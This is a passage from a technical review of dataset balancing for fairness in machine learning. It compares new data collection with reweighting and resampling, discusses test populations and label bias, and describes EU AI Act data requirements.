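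## Does it matter whether balance comes from new records or from reused ones?

An analyst can reach a given tau by collecting more records from the small group, or by weighting, oversampling or undersampling existing records. All four methods produce the same mix of groups, so a model would learn the same rule from any of them if data were unlimited. The choice matters when data is limited, because only collection adds information about the small group.

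The running example has 200 records from group A and 800 from group B, with base rates of 20% and 50%. The table shows the result of each route at tau = 0.8. The last two columns give the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of each group's estimated base rate, in percentage points.

| Route | Distinct records from A | Distinct records from B | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
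|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting 440 more from A | 640 | 800 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Weighting | 200 | 800 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Oversampling A | 200 | 800 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Undersampling B | 200 | 250 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Collecting new records cuts the error for A by almost half. Weighting changes neither group's error, and oversampling barely changes them (the error for A rises slightly because 640 is not a multiple of 200). Undersampling increases the error for B without reducing the error for A. Effective sample size doesn't show this difference between the groups because it describes averages over the whole table.

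Reused records can still help A when a model has to compromise between the groups, because they give mistakes on A more weight. But they add no information about A beyond what is in the original 200 records. Proposition 1 of Rolf and colleagues likewise supports collecting records in the right proportions over weighting them afterwards.

### How far the smaller group limits accuracy

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) prove a limit on what any method can achieve with few records from one group. The limit is for the worst case, meaning the hardest data of a given kind.

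In their setting, each record has a single feature x between 0 and 1. Some values of x are more common in one group than in the other, but people with the same x have the same chance of a positive label regardless of group. Balancing therefore can't change the best classifier, and limited data is the only difficulty. If x changes by 0.1, the chance of a positive label changes by at most ten percentage points. The test population is half one group and half the other.

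The excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. Let v be the overlap between the groups, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between their distributions of x. (The paper calls this tau, but it has nothing to do with the tau of a constraint.) For any learning method, there are data on which the expected excess risk is at least

1 / ( 200 × ( n_min × (2 − v) + n_maj × v )^(1/3) )

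where n_min and n_maj are the numbers of records from the smaller and larger groups. If the groups don't overlap, n_maj disappears and the limit is proportional to n_min^(−1/3). Halving it then takes eight times as many records from the smaller group, and extra records from the larger group don't lower it at all.

The proof builds a family of datasets that are hard to tell apart:

1. Divide the range of x into K equal bins.
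2. In each bin, make the positive label slightly more likely than 1/2 on one side and slightly less likely on the other. A coin toss decides which side is which.
3. Put most of the larger group in the lower half of the range and most of the smaller group in the upper half.
4. Ask how well any method could recover the coin tosses from the records in each bin.

Suppose there are ten bins, 1,000 records from the smaller group and no overlap. The five upper bins contain about 200 records each, all from the smaller group. The chance of a positive label is always within 1.25 percentage points of 50%, and detecting such a small difference reliably would take thousands of records. A method that guesses in the upper bins loses about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on average. More records would make these differences detectable, but the proof can then use narrower bins with even smaller differences.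 Setting the number of bins, K, close to the cube root of the number of records from the smaller group gives the n_min^(−1/3) rate.

Undersampling achieves the same rate. Chatterji and colleagues keep every record from the smaller group and an equal number from the larger one, divide the range into about n_min^(1/3) bins, and predict the more common label in each bin. They prove that the excess risk is at most a constant times n_min^(−1/3) for any degree of overlap.

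"Optimal" here means optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose two groups have 200 and 800 records and no overlap. If the larger group's excess risk follows the same cube-root rule, discarding 600 of its records would raise that risk by a factor of about 1.6. Using all the data would make the average excess risk across the two groups about 18% lower than undersampling would. The theorem shows that no method can beat undersampling by much in the worst case when overlap is low, but it doesn't show that weighting is any worse.

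### When the larger group's records help

The larger group's records become useful when the overlap multiplied by n_maj/n_min is well above 1. With 200 and 800 records, the ratio is 4, so the turning point is an overlap of about 0.25. Even complete overlap lowers the limit by only 26% compared with none, because the limit falls with the cube root of the number of records. With 200 and 80,000 records, the turning point is an overlap of 0.0025, and undersampling could waste a lot of useful data.

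Some sensitive groups seem to overlap enough for a model to learn about one from records of another, although Chatterji and colleagues think this is rare among real groups. Alloula and colleagues found that chest X-ray models represent men and women much more similarly than frontal and lateral views, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal about one sex from records of the other. For groups like these, discarding records to reach tau = 0.8 may noticeably reduce accuracy and bring little benefit.

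A small experiment in the same paper compares new records with reused ones fairly directly. The researchers started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, and trained networks with weights that corrected for the imbalance. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than two points better than adding dogs alone. The weights had already made the dogs count as much as the cats, so the six points came from having more distinct dogs. But cats and dogs are labels here, rather than sensitive groups, and a second theorem in the paper shows that extra records of the more common label don't improve the worst-case rate even if the two labels overlap completely. Sensitive groups that share patterns should benefit more from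 each other's records.

### Why weights can lose their effect in neural networks

When a model can't fit every record, the record weights affect which mistakes it makes. A large neural network can often fit every record in its training set, and then there are no training mistakes to trade off.

Suppose a single feature separates the labels perfectly, with the highest negative record at 2 and the lowest positive one at 6. The cutoff with the widest margin on both sides is 4, whether each record counts once or a hundred times. If undersampling removes the record at 2 and the next highest negative is at 1, the cutoff moves to 3.5. When a linear model is trained for long enough on separable data, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps) converges to the widest-margin solution. That solution depends on where the records lie and not on their weights, so reweighting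 doesn't change it. Oversampling with exact copies doesn't either, because each copy lies where the original does. Collecting new records and undersampling both change the set of distinct records, so they can still move the boundary.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way. They trained networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer had any clear relationship to the weights, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training photographs. Undersampling one class did shift the predictions, and weighting did not shift them back.

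Stopping training early, before the network had fitted all the training data, restored some of the weighting's effect. So did an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients and so keeps the network away from the widest-margin solution. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of a penalty that has no obvious connection to it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a mathematical account of these findings in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

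These experiments weighted labels, but the argument about margins also holds for group weights. The argument is weaker for short training runs. For BERT, a pretrained language model, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers normally fine-tune the model for three or four.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Large networks can do especially badly on small groups when some other attribute predicts the label well for most records. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in the CelebA photographs. They defined four groups by hair colour and sex, and weighted the groups equally. Blond men were by far the smallest group. The smallest network mislabelled 25.6% of the photographs in its worst group. The largest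 networks fitted every training photograph and had a lower average error, but they mislabelled more than 60% of test photographs in the worst group.

Undersampling the groups to equal size reversed this pattern, so that larger networks did better on the worst group as well as on average. The best results on CelebA were:

| Method | Share of training photographs used | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
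|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with weights | 100% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Large network with undersampling | 3.4% | 88.9% | 84.9% |

Discarding nearly 97% of the photographs raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points without lowering the average.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend toward solutions that require memorizing as few records as possible. One of their simulations has 3,000 records, in which a misleading attribute matches the label for 2,700. A model that relies on the attribute has to memorize the 300 exceptions. The features that determine the label are noisy and give the wrong answer for about 16% of records, so a model that relies on them has to memorize about 480. Relying on the misleading attribute therefore requires less memorization, and weighting the records differently doesn't change either count.

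If undersampling makes the four combinations of label and attribute equally common, 600 records remain. The attribute now predicts the wrong label for 300 of them and the genuine features for only about 95, so a model now makes fewer errors by relying on the genuine features.

A constraint on only the shares of men and women would not do this. The CelebA training data in these experiments contain about 94,500 women and 68,300 men, a representation rate of 0.72. Reaching 0.8 would require discarding about 9,200 women, roughly 6% of all the photographs, and would leave the number of blond men at 1,387. Undersampling to meet a representation-rate constraint can therefore discard much less data than these experiments suggest, but it also leaves most of the link between sex and hair colour in place.

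### Simple balancing on four benchmarks

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods. Two of their four datasets contain images. The others are Civil Comments and MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The groups again combine a label with an attribute. Their "reweighting" changes how often training draws each record, so in practice it is a form of oversampling. Group DRO, the strongest of the elaborate methods, keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

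| Dataset | No balancing | Balanced drawing | Undersampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Civil Comments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

The paper doesn't report overall accuracy, so the CelebA figures from Sagawa and colleagues are better evidence of how undersampling affects average accuracy. Undersampling and balanced drawing perform about equally well here, even though undersampling discards many records. Undersampling also took only 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33. Simple balancing gives good results except on MultiNLI, where undersampling would keep only about 4% of the records and the misleading attribute (a word such as "no" or "never") appears in too few sentences to dominate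 training.

Balanced drawing needed careful tuning. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, its mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with 1.5 for undersampling. Accuracy under ordinary training also fell, by 9.4 points, so balancing may not have caused most of the 12-point drop. Tuning by overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the results by 17.2 points for balanced drawing and 10.4 for undersampling. An analyst who wants these gains therefore needs group labels in the data used for tuning.

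Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early stopping is a hidden form of undersampling, because a short run draws only some of the large groups' records. If a group has N records and training draws from it k times, the expected number of distinct records is

N × ( 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k )

They calculate that on CelebA the best model saw 44% of the majority's photographs in three passes. But if each pass makes as many draws as there are photographs, one pass would cover about 44% and three would cover more than 80%. Early stopping probably helps mostly by preventing the network from memorizing the exceptions.

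### Pretrained models since 2024

Most current image and language models start from a network already trained on far more data. Recent experiments suggest that how the data is balanced still matters for these models, though mainly for the worst-off group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports striking differences between ways of balancing the labels during fine-tuning, and finds that a mixture of two methods can do better than either alone.

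*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found that the choice of balancing method hardly affected average accuracy but did affect worst-group accuracy. For Swin-Tiny, a pretrained image model, choosing between undersampling, oversampling and weighting had a large effect on worst-group accuracy, both when the researchers fine-tuned the model with balanced labels and when they retrained its final layer with balanced groups.

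Weighting can still help, however. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives each record its own weight. Across four benchmarks, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 1.0 point higher than that of a leading method that retrains the final layer on balanced data. It also did better than Group DRO while using fewer group labels, which suggests that the whole network does not always need to be trained on weighted data.

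A single run in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) shows the usual trade-off. On Waterbirds, rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the large groups lost one to two points each. The two small groups make up only 5% of the training data, so if both gained about as much as the worst group, overall accuracy on that mix would change by less than a point. However, the 57.3% baseline was low. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the same benchmark by carefully tuning ordinary training, so part of the gain might have been available without rebalancing.

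For text models, Tan and colleagues included oversampling and undersampling among the 19 methods in their DeconDTN toolkit, and used sex and race as attributes in two of their datasets. They conclude that removing the correlation between attribute and label from the training data is still a strong baseline. Like most of this research, their finding concerns changes to the link between group and label, so it provides little evidence about constraints on group shares alone.

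### Collecting records under a fixed budget

If new records are better than reused ones, an analyst with limited money has to decide whose to collect. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, treat this as an optimization problem. A record from group k costs c_k, the budget is B, and M_k is the model's expected performance on group k for a given allocation. The analyst gives each group's performance a value a_k and solves

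maximize Σ a_k × M_k, subject to Σ c_k × n_k ≤ B

Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 to label in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Performance is the square root of the number of useful images, where an image from another country counts as 0.3 of an image. A country's own images count fully, except in country 2, where they count as half. The last column is the average of the four performances:

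| Allocation | Images from countries 1 to 4 | Representation rate | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 1 | 18.8 |
| Best at tau = 0.8 | 227, 182, 182, 227 | 0.8 | 19.1 |
| Best without a constraint | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 0 | 21.4 |

The middle row applies a representation-rate constraint to their formulas. The analyst loses most of the possible improvement because the constraint requires buying expensive images from country 3 and less useful ones from country 2. Country 2 does slightly better with no images of its own than with equal shares (17.3 against 16.7), since the cheaper allocation provides 1,000 images instead of 800. But performance in country 3 falls from 19.5 to 17.3. The result also depends on the assumption that images carry over between countries at a rate of 30%. If they didn't carry over at all, a country with no images would have a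 performance of zero.

In practice nobody knows the learning curves in advance, so the method of Cai and colleagues buys records in small batches. After each batch, it uses the last five measurements to estimate how much each group's performance has been improving per record, then buys the next batch for the group with the greatest expected gain. Cai and colleagues prove that always choosing the greatest gain is optimal if each group's improvement slows as its records accumulate and one group's records don't affect how fast another improves. The second condition holds when each group has a separate model.

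The researchers tested the method on simulated genetic risk scores for people of European and African ancestry. In the simulation, the score worked better for people of African ancestry at every sample size and also improved faster. Always collecting from the group with the less accurate score therefore meant that all the new records came from people of European ancestry, for very little gain. The researchers chose the settings to produce this pattern. Real scores tend to be worse for people of African descent, who make up only 2% of participants in the underlying genetic studies. Still, the example shows that low accuracy isn't enough reason to expect large gains from more records.

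### Who bears the burden of new records

Besides costing money, collecting new records can expose the smaller group to more privacy risk. In a town with 1,000 members of group A and 9,000 of group B, a dataset with 500 people from each group includes half of A and under 6% of B. Each member of A is nine times as likely to have their medical history or face in the file. If the data leaks or is later used to track people, the harm falls disproportionately on the group the constraint was supposed to help.

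The need for consent makes new records harder to collect, because researchers have to approach a much larger fraction of a small group, and people with reason to distrust them may refuse. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, in which case the new records would reduce random error but introduce bias. Pressing people to take part, or collecting their data without asking, would add records but undermine their right to refuse.

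Cai and colleagues accept that some datasets shouldn't grow, such as those on people's contact with police and the criminal legal system, or those where privacy matters more than performance or fairness. For these they suggest synthetic data or a different model. Weighting and resampling are also available and require no new records.

### A comparison of all four routes

One experiment could settle the question for a given task. Researchers would need a dataset with many records from both groups, so that they could withhold most of them and reveal them later as "new" records. They would set aside a test set, draw 200 records from A and 800 from B, and bring the sample to tau = 0.8 by each of the four routes in the first table.

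Collection also makes the dataset larger, so the experiment needs two controls. The first adds 440 records in the original proportions, 88 from A and 352 from B, to show how much of any gain comes from size alone. The second collects 445 records from A and 555 from B, which keeps the total at 1,000. Researchers would repeat everything over many random draws, with a simple model and a pretrained network, and train the network both briefly and until it fits every record. For each group they would report accuracy and the false negative rate.

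If collection improves A's accuracy much more than weighting does, and more than the first control, A needed more distinct records. If weighting does as well as collection, the original 200 records were enough but had too little influence. If undersampling beats weighting only in the network that has fitted every record, memorization is the likely reason, and stopping training earlier might work as well without discarding records.

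## Which population and whose labels should accuracy be measured on?

Whether balancing a dataset lowers accuracy depends on the test set. In the earlier example of a model that couldn't see group membership, balancing lowered accuracy by four points in the original population and raised it by 20 points in a population with equal groups. Both comparisons used the same classifiers. Published experiments also use different test populations. For example, Celis and colleagues tested on the original mix of groups, while Wu and colleagues tested on a balanced one.

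An analyst can test a model on the population it will serve, on a population with groups of equal size, or on data with labels corrected for past bias. Making the groups equal only changes how much each group counts, while correcting the labels changes which predictions count as right and so needs more justification.

### Weighting people equally or groups equally

Suppose a model is right for 80% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and for 90% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, but it would be 85% if the two groups were equal in size. Both figures can be calculated from the accuracy for each group and the group's share of the population.

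Accuracy should be measured on the real population when the aim is to predict how many mistakes an institution will make. A hospital that screens 10,000 people with this model should expect about 1,050 errors, while the equal-groups figure would give an overestimate of 1,500. Equal groups are more useful when a developer doesn't know the mix in advance, for example because many hospitals will buy the model, or when the aim is to compare how well models work for every group.

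The real population is the people the model makes predictions about, who may not be its users. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that reads X-rays. Doctors use it, but the test set should represent patients.

Bergman and colleagues also object to the usual random sampling of test records, because the majority then dominates the results. In a random test set of 1,000 people, a 5% minority has only 50 members, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. With 500 people from each group, that standard error falls to 1.8 points. This is a good reason to test equal numbers, but how much each group should count is a separate question. The analyst can test 500 people from each group and then weight the minority's result by 5% and the majority's by 95%. The estimate for the whole population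 is then only slightly less precise than with random sampling, with a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 1.0.

Equal numbers of test examples from each group may not be enough, because one group can be more varied than another. In a hypothetical example from Bergman and colleagues, hate speech in Portugal contains ten times as many distinct words and phrases as hate speech in Brazil. A test of a Portuguese-language filter might then need ten times as many examples from Portugal, although far fewer people live there. Neither equal nor proportional shares would produce that test set. Of 32 papers that Bergman and colleagues reviewed from a 2022 conference track on datasets, only three explicitly considered groups.

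### When past bias has distorted the data

Both tests assume that the labels are correct and that no group's positive records are missing. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study the case where this is false for one group.

Their population has an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, each with its own best classifier. The two classifiers accept the same fraction p of their groups, and each is wrong at random about a fraction η of people. The true base rates are therefore equal. The data on the advantaged group are accurate, but one or both of these biases affect the disadvantaged group:

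- Under-representation: each positive record stays in the data with probability β and otherwise disappears.
- Labelling bias: each positive record receives a negative label with probability ν.

Take 900 disadvantaged job applicants, with p = 1/2, η = 1/3 and β = 1/3:

| Best classifier's decision | True positives and negatives | Positives and negatives left in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 300 and 150 | 100 and 150 |
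| Reject | 150 and 300 | 50 and 300 |

In the true population, the best classifier is correct for 600 of the 900 applicants (67%), and rejecting everyone is correct for 450 (50%). In the 600 records that remain in the data, the same classifier is correct for 400 (67%), and rejecting everyone is correct for 450 (75%). Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects the whole group, and that classifier would also score higher on a test set with the same bias.

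A constraint on group shares can't repair this. Weighting every remaining record by 1.5 restores the group to its original size, but negatives still outnumber positives by 225 to 150 among the people the best classifier would accept. Weighting only the positive records by 3 restores the original table exactly.

### Which constraints recover the best classifier

Blum and Stangl's main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. The best classifier satisfies it even on the biased data, because positives go missing at random. In the example, it accepts 300 of the 450 positives before the bias and 100 of the 150 that remain.

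Equal opportunity also makes it expensive to reject the whole disadvantaged group, because the classifier would have to reject the whole advantaged group too. If there are 1,800 advantaged applicants, that adds 300 mistakes among them and saves only 50 apparent mistakes in the disadvantaged group. In general, if r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, the constraint recovers the best classifier from under-represented data when

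(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The two terms measure how far positives outnumber negatives among the people the best classifier accepts in each group. In the example, the condition holds as long as the disadvantaged group is less than three-quarters of the population. A similar theorem covers both biases together and holds no matter how severe they are, if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3.

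Other methods work in fewer cases:

| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Weighting positives to equalize base rates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes (see below) | No |
| Group weights | No | No | No |

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. It fails under labelling bias because a qualified applicant with a wrong negative label counts as a false positive when the best classifier accepts them.

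Demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions) fails when positives are missing from the data. For example, if half of each group is positive, the best classifier is perfect and half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing, that classifier accepts 1/3 of the disadvantaged group's remaining records and 1/2 of the other group's, so the constraint rules it out. Demographic parity does not seem to have similar limitations under labelling bias, although Blum and Stangl write that it does. Changing labels removes no records, so the best classifiers still accept the same fraction of each group, and the condition for recovering them works out to be the same as for equal opportunity.

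Weighting fails when two biases cancel out in the base rate. Suppose 300 of 1,200 disadvantaged people are truly positive and the best classifier is perfect. Two-thirds of the negatives are missing from the data, and half of the positives are labeled negative. The data then contain 150 people with positive labels and 450 with negative ones, so the base rate is still 25% and the weights change nothing. But half of the people who should be accepted have negative labels, so ordinary training does not favor the best classifier over rejecting everyone. Adding group weights would also correct the group shares, but it would not solve this problem.

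The theorem assumes unlimited data and, more importantly, equal true base rates. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, the gap in base rates was real and removing it caused missed cases, whereas in Blum and Stangl's model the gap comes from biased data and removing it can restore the best classifier. An analyst can't tell from the data alone which situation applies, since 600 records with a base rate of 25% look the same whether or not 300 positives are missing. The analyst needs outside evidence. Blum and Stangl mention offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

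*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal-opportunity result to any data distribution, provided the amount of bias meets certain conditions. The extended result still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair already, which is usually the point in dispute.

### The same classifiers on real and adjusted data

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) tested the same classifiers on real-world data and on data from a "fair world", where a sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features such as debt.

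They simulated credit applications from two equally large groups, generating a real-world and a fair-world dataset in each of 25 runs. They then trained 11 boosted-tree models on the real-world data, with an increasing penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions. In the last model, the gap was at most about one percentage point. As the gap narrowed, the models' AUC fell on real-world test data but rose on fair-world test data.

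Nobody can observe the fair world outside a simulation, so Leininger and colleagues also tried two methods of approximating it. Both methods give people in one group the values found at the same rank in the other group's distribution. For example, an applicant with the median debt for their own group would receive the other group's median debt. On both kinds of adjusted data, AUC again rose as the gap narrowed.

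They repeated this with 83,808 Wisconsin mortgage applications from 2022. About 5% of the applicants were Black and the rest were white, and lenders approved 48.6% of the Black applicants and 67.9% of the white ones. The original data showed a trade-off and the adjusted data showed the reverse, although the changes in AUC were small. Models trained and tested on the adjusted data had an AUC of 0.712 or 0.713, compared with 0.716 for the original data.

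One objection is that the adjusted world is an assumption. If an analyst changes the test data so that the groups have the same outcomes, a model that predicts similar outcomes for both groups will tend to score better, whether the original gap came from discrimination or from real differences in ability to repay. Leininger and colleagues use the rise in AUC to check that their adjustment worked, so that rise can't also be evidence that the adjustment was right.

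They acknowledge that their methods need a correct diagram of causes and effects, and that they treated every effect of race on the outcome as unjust. A lender might reply that debt affects repayment whatever caused it, and that borrowers repay from their actual incomes. The Wisconsin data can't settle this because the label was whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The study also provides little evidence about representation-rate constraints, since its penalty equalized outcomes and did not change the group shares.

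Corrected labels are most convincing when the correction rests on independent evidence. For example, a panel of radiologists could reread the chest X-rays that Weng and colleagues suspected were mislabeled. Without such evidence, a fair-world test can still show how well a model serves a stated policy goal, but it doesn't measure how often the model's predictions will come true.

### What the EU AI Act requires

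Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires representative data but not equal group shares. It covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and they must take account of the place and setting where it is meant to be used.

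The Act's standard is closer to matching a population than to balancing groups. If a system will serve a town where 5% of people belong to a minority, data in the same proportions could comply even though its representation rate is only 0.05, while perfectly balanced data from another country might not. The Act doesn't require an exact match, though. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for extra minority records, and providers must also look for and reduce biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A combination of datasets can meet the standard even if no single one does. The Commission's summary is stricter than the law because it omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", but the Commission states on the same page that its summaries aren't binding.

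*Recital 67*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that these standards cover labels too. A wrong diagnosis is plainly an error, but an accurately recorded loan refusal is harder to call one, even if the lender discriminated. The duty to reduce bias might still apply to the refusal. The Act therefore gives clearer support for correcting mistaken labels than for changing accurate ones to reflect a fair world.

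None of these data requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

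The same regulation replaced Article 10(5), on using sensitive data to correct bias, with a new Article 4a, which is already in force. Providers of high-risk systems may, exceptionally, process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

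This matters for representation-rate constraints because balancing by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity. Sex is not a special category in EU law, so balancing by sex doesn't need this permission. The deletion rule could also make it harder to measure group accuracy again after a model update.

### Who should choose the target

The strongest case for equal shares is that a model should work equally well for everyone it affects, whatever the size of their group. With proportional shares, a developer can neglect a small group and barely lower the overall score. Bergman and colleagues illustrate different kinds of representation by contrasting the US Senate, where every state has two seats, with an opinion poll.

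The strongest argument for proportional shares is that they count every person's error equally. If a minority is 5% of the population, equal shares make an error about one of its members count 19 times as much as an error about anyone else. Overall accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined under equal shares, but not under proportional shares.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, avoid choosing between the two. Their tool for image generators lets the user set the mix of people shown, such as equal shares or the real proportions in an occupation, and records the target so that others can challenge it. When no statistics exist, as for "a smiling person", it defaults to equal shares of six skin types. Nizam and Davis don't claim that any target is correct.

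Leaving the choice to the user is reasonable for pictures, but less so for loans or medical tests, where the user is a bank or a hospital and the errors affect other people. Bergman and colleagues recommend consulting the affected communities and subject experts, including on which groups to count. Standard categories often come from the census or discrimination law and may not fit other countries. The groups that matter in India, for example, differ from those in the United States.

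A data scientist is well placed to decide how many records a reliable test needs, but an institution that answers to the people affected should decide how much each group's errors count. The institution should publish the target population before anyone tests the model. Otherwise, a developer can test the model on several populations and report only the best result.
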